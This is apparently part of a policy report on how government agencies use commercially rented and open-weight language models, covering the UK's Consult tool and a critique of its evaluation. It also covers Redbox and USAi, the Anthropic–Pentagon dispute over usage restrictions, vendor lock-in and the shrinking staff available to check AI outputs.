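Suppose a man asks a tax authority's chatbot whether he must pay tax on £3,000 he made by selling old furniture. The agency's software searches its guidance and picks three passages. It combines them with his question and the agency's standing instructions in one prompt, which it sends to the company's model. The model writes an answer. The agency's software checks that the answer cites one of the passages, then shows it to the man.

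| Step | What the agency can log | What it can test and change | Whether it can reproduce the step a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the guidance | The question and the passages found | Everything | Yes, if it kept the old guidance and software |
| Write the prompt | The full text | Everything | Yes |
| Generate the answer | The answer, and the model's version if the company supplies it | It can test any question, but can change only a few settings or switch models | Only if the company still runs that version, and the wording may differ |
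| Check and display the answer | The result of each check | Everything | Yes |

If the answer is wrong, staff can use the log to find where to start. An outdated passage is the agency's mistake, and an employee can correct it within the hour. If the passages were right and the model misread them, staff can add an instruction, such as to ask whether the seller trades regularly, and rerun their test questions. They still won't know why the model made the mistake, so they can't be sure the instruction will work for questions they haven't thought of.

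Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If the model gets the furniture question wrong 4 times in 100, asking it once will miss the problem 96% of the time. The agency therefore has to ask its important questions many times, and repeat the whole test whenever the company changes the model. If the man complains after the company has retired the model, the agency can prove what it told him but cannot run the question again.

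### Running the model on government machines

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so an agency can download the model and run it on its own machines. The developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. The agency can archive it together with the software that ran it. With the model's randomness turned off, the agency should then be able to reproduce an old answer at least closely. An auditor can submit a million test questions without a company's permission. People's questions, which may mention their debts or health, can stay on the government's computers.

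In return, the agency has to do work that the company would have done, such as buying or renting suitable computers, protecting them, and deciding when to replace the model. The best rented models may also be more capable, and a chatbot that gives more wrong answers serves taxpayers poorly even if auditors can examine every answer. Having the weights also doesn't make the model readable. The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's 500 decision trees could understand them only by running them, and a large language model has billions of weights.

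An agency can also use its own cloud account to access a company's model. This can keep the agency's data separate from other customers' data, but the company keeps the weights and decides how long each version remains available.

### What the British government rents for Humphrey

Britain has used this last arrangement for Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. A government team called the Incubator for AI develops the tools. The team has about 60 people, according to *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026). The tools run on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Woutersen, 2025, *UK government AI uses models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*).

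The best documented of these tools is Consult, which sorts the responses that people send to public consultations. The technology department, DSIT, published an entry for it, *Consult*, in the algorithmic transparency register in May 2025. DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, but the same entry names the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI developed and Microsoft hosted on its Azure cloud. The "No" is defensible because no company wrote Consult, but anyone searching the register for tools that depend on a supplier would miss this one. DSIT also gave the version of the programming interface instead of the model's, so the entry doesn't identify which release of GPT-4o Consult used.

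DSIT listed the opacity of proprietary models as a risk and relied on officials to review and edit the results. It said that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see the consultation data or train models on it.

The Incubator for AI has published the code around the model in two parts, a package called ThemeFinder that contains the AI steps and the application that officials use. An outsider can therefore read how Consult instructs the model, whereas Civio spent seven years in dispute with the Spanish government over BOSCO's code. According to the Incubator's notes for developers, ThemeFinder works with a range of language models, so the government could change supplier without rewriting the tool. In the same notes, the Incubator advises against using ThemeFinder for critical work yet.

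The Incubator is itself a supplier within government, as Sweden's planned AI workshop would be. A department that uses Consult signs an agreement with the Incubator and must complete its own data protection assessment. If Consult misrepresents what people wrote, the department must answer for that, even though its staff neither wrote the prompts nor built the model.

### How the Incubator tested Consult

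Consult uses a model to read the answers to a consultation question and propose a list of themes, such as "worried about losing income". Officials edit and approve the list. The model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to each answer, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest published test, which used a DWP consultation on health and disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers. Two people independently checked each of the first 17,000, and one person checked each of the rest. The reviewers saw Consult's choices and added or removed themes where they disagreed.

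The Incubator used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure agreement between Consult and the reviewer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found and the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If the reviewer assigns "income" and "travel" to an answer and Consult assigns only "income", the two shares are 0.5 and 1, and the F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

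The Incubator tested Consult separately on answers that people had sent through a campaign website.

| Answers | Comparison | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Main consultation, first phase | One reviewer with another | 0.710 |
| Main consultation, second phase | Consult with a reviewer | 0.816 |
| Main consultation, check after it closed | Consult with a reviewer | 0.849 |
| Campaign website, first phase | One reviewer with another | about 0.48 |
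| Campaign website, first phase | Consult with each reviewer | about 0.46 and 0.42 |
| Campaign website, second phase | Consult with a reviewer | about 0.86 |

The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because it agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. This comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its choices. Each reviewer differs from Consult only by their own changes, but they differ from each other by both sets of changes. In the second phase, reviewers left 73% of answers unchanged. If two such reviewers made unrelated changes, they would give identical themes for only about 53% of answers, and Consult would look better than either of them. The actual figure was 65%, but the design still favours Consult unless reviewers mostly make the same corrections. A reviewer in a hurry may also accept a plausible suggestion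 that they would not have thought of themselves, and the median check took 19 seconds.

A fairer test would have people sort the answers without seeing Consult's suggestions. The Incubator seems to have done this on a small scale in 2024, when two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to three questions and a senior colleague decided the right themes. According to DSIT, Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time and the advisers 70–73%. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, which shows how subjective the task is. Consult may well have improved since.

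The campaign results are harder to interpret. Consult's score rose from 0.44 to 0.86 between the two phases, although the questions were the same. In the main consultation, policy experts gave feedback on the list of themes between the phases, and a clearer list may explain part of the rise in both the main consultation and the campaign results. A score that can change this much depends on much more than the quality of the model.

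The evidence is reassuring for a minister who wants to know which concerns were most common. Among the 140 themes that each appeared in at least 5% of answers to a question, the reviewers' changes moved a theme by an average of half a place in the ranking, and only four themes moved by more than two places. Consult also scored about the same for people with a disability (0.819) and without one (0.815), but the Incubator did not test other characteristics.

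The evidence is weaker for people who made unusual points. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult omitted far more themes than it wrongly added. They marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as raising something not on the list. One of those might have come from a wheelchair user who noticed that a proposed rule contradicted another, and consultations exist partly to find such mistakes. When DSIT used ThemeFinder on 800 responses of its own, the policy team still had to read them all to write the report, according to Incubator for AI's *Insights*.

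*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult scored 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses. The Incubator could use the stored judgements from all these tests to check a new model when OpenAI or another company replaces an old one. But the reviewers made those judgements by editing the old model's choices, so the judgements will tend to favour the old model over an equally good successor.

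Consult was still a pilot in late 2026. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that the tool had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and that all central departments should get access from 2027, subject to further testing. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that the team cannot take on new consultations and that interested civil servants can join a waiting list.

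### Public code and shared platforms

Redbox, another Humphrey tool, shows how an agency can gain from public code. The Incubator built this chatbot when many civil servants had no approved way to use a language model with sensitive documents. DSIT's *Redbox* explains that the Incubator held one large account with the model companies, so departments did not need their own. More than 6,000 civil servants used it. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that the Incubator then retired Redbox because Microsoft packages the government had already bought included similar tools.

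The Department for Business and Trade carried on with its own version of Redbox. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) reports that the department got Redbox running within a month in 2024 and had since changed it substantially, adding a tool that checks briefings for ministers and one that finds information about companies. When the Incubator retired its Redbox code in December 2025, the department already had a product it could maintain. A customer of a commercial chatbot cannot maintain it after the vendor drops it. But the department now has to find and fix faults without the central team's help.

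Other departments made different choices. The tax authority, HMRC, began buying 32,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 and planned to have 50,000 in 2026 (Horton, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, 2025). The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a separate tool that does much the same job as Consult. In *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), the Government Digital Service admitted that departments had repeatedly done similar work in parallel, and said it would concentrate on fewer, larger projects. Fewer tools would be easier to test properly, though a fault in one would affect more departments.

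Local councils mostly lack the staff to write such tools, so public code may help them more. The Incubator tested Minute, which transcribes and summarises meetings, with 400 users in 22 councils and then released the code. In May 2026 it opened Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records, to every council in England and promised to publish the code by the end of the year. Early testing had suggested that Extract could do one or two hours' work in under a minute. The Incubator's later evaluation, based on more than 400 records, estimated that it would cut the total time by only about half, because people had to review and correct the results. The evaluation called Extract "not suitable to be an automated solution", a finding that a company selling the product would have had less reason to publish.

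In the United States, GSA has also moved from a chatbot for its own staff, described in Carahsoft's *Inside GSA’s AI Transformation* (2025), to a shared platform called USAi, which opened in August 2025 and lets federal agencies try models from several companies. A platform like this could put the same test questions to every model and publish the results, which few agencies could afford to do alone. It also makes switching easier if a company withdraws a model. An agency would still have to retest its prompts, which may work well with one model and badly with another. It would also need GSA's cooperation to investigate an old answer if the logs were on GSA's machines.

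### Anthropic's limits on military use

A company that rents out a model can also restrict how customers use it, which matters a great deal to an army but rarely to somebody sorting consultation responses.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what followed, drawing on a court opinion. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept,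 and it refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's two prohibitions in effect specified what a system built on Claude must not do. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having that power, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, argued that one private company should not control the military's rules and policies. The department also doubted that it could rely on Claude in an operation if the model had built-in restrictions and the contract was in dispute. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on autonomous weapons and surveillance, had misused a security law, and had avoided the normal process for cancelling a contract.

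The government had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government said it would appeal.

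On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

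The Pentagon has a good point about accountability. Voters can remove a government that wages war badly, but not a company's board, and a vendor that can forbid surveillance could later, for commercial reasons, forbid something useful. But a supplier's refusal can also protect people the agency is about to harm. If FAST had declined to program Michigan's rule that silence meant fraud, the state would at least have had to explain why it wanted the rule. An "any lawful use" clause also leaves the limits to legislation, which may barely cover new technology and which the government's own lawyers interpret first. Congress could settle the matter by legislating limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Until it does, openly stated terms are better than hidden ones, because the agency can read them and choose another vendor.

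The Pentagon has had difficulty replacing Anthropic's models. In their opinion article *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) write that these were the first foundation models on classified military networks. In late October, well after the 180 days had passed, they thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Press reports suggested that it was using OpenAI's models more but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

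The AI model in a government tool can be several layers down. The military uses a platform called Maven Smart System to combine data from sensors and other sources and to recommend targets. The public paid for its development, but the software company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The Pentagon depends on Palantir to replace any of these models, and someone then has to check whether the new model summarises intelligence as accurately as the old one. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee such systems, starting with the data, while still buying some commercial technology. The Pentagon has since made deals with other companies that appear to give it more say over how it uses their models, but it is still renting them.

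### Cheap offers and later dependence

Replacing a model is harder if an agency adopted it without planning to pay for it. In 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements with technology companies to offer federal agencies AI tools at reduced prices. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares these agreements with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and treats that upgrade as a warning that seemingly free offers have costs.

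A low initial price can make an agency dependent on a vendor without anyone behaving badly. Suppose an agency pays $1 for the first year of a chatbot for 5,000 employees. They save 300 prompts, connect the chatbot to the document system and stop using an older search tool, which the agency then cancels. In the second year, the vendor charges $20 a month per employee, or $1.2 million for the year. A competitor offers the same service for $900,000, but moving and retesting everything would cost $500,000, so the agency stays with its vendor. If it had compared three-year prices at the start, it might have chosen the competitor.

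Buying software in bundles has a similar effect. The government had already paid for Microsoft's packages, so Redbox was an extra cost and could lose its place to Copilot without being worse. Closing it may well have been right on value for money, but the government gave up a tool whose prompts and code it controlled, and few of the savings from a bundle remain once a department has no alternative to it. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said at an event that AI was "more like a utility than a capital investment" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A utility customer owns nothing when the payments stop, so an agency should at least keep its own prompts, logs and test questions in a form that another supplier can use.

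### Who checks the answers

All these tools depend on people to catch the model's mistakes, and some agencies no longer have enough staff to do that. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said at the same event in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff and contract support for it. He wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to do the work and report back, but only if they had minimal access and the agency monitored its networks continuously. Those precautions limit the damage an agent can do to computers, but they wouldn't reveal that it had misread a farmer's application.

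Officials elsewhere disagreed with him or had found other methods. A senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop. The agency that looks after American nuclear weapons allows only specific models and monitors them continuously, which makes testing more manageable. Cuts have also affected the offices that check suppliers. Dudley reports that a small federal office responsible for cloud security was an early target of the administration's cost-cutting team, and that the supposedly independent assessors the government relies on are paid by the companies they assess.

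English councils have fewer specialists. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff in the summer of 2025, mainly about services for children with special educational needs. One described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes. Others said that staff secretly used ChatGPT and pasted in confidential case notes. A council that doesn't know about this has no logs, tests or contract covering that use, and a parent who challenges a report on their child could not find out that a chatbot had drafted part of it. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, though one participant said their council had over a thousand ChatGPT users a month.

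Even well-staffed departments will be tempted to check less as the tools improve. DSIT said in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually, although they would still review the themes and how responses were sorted into them. Reading 100,000 answers at 19 seconds each would take one official about 14 weeks. Reading a random sample of 2,000 would take less than two days and would show how often Consult makes mistakes, provided officials sort those answers before seeing Consult's results.
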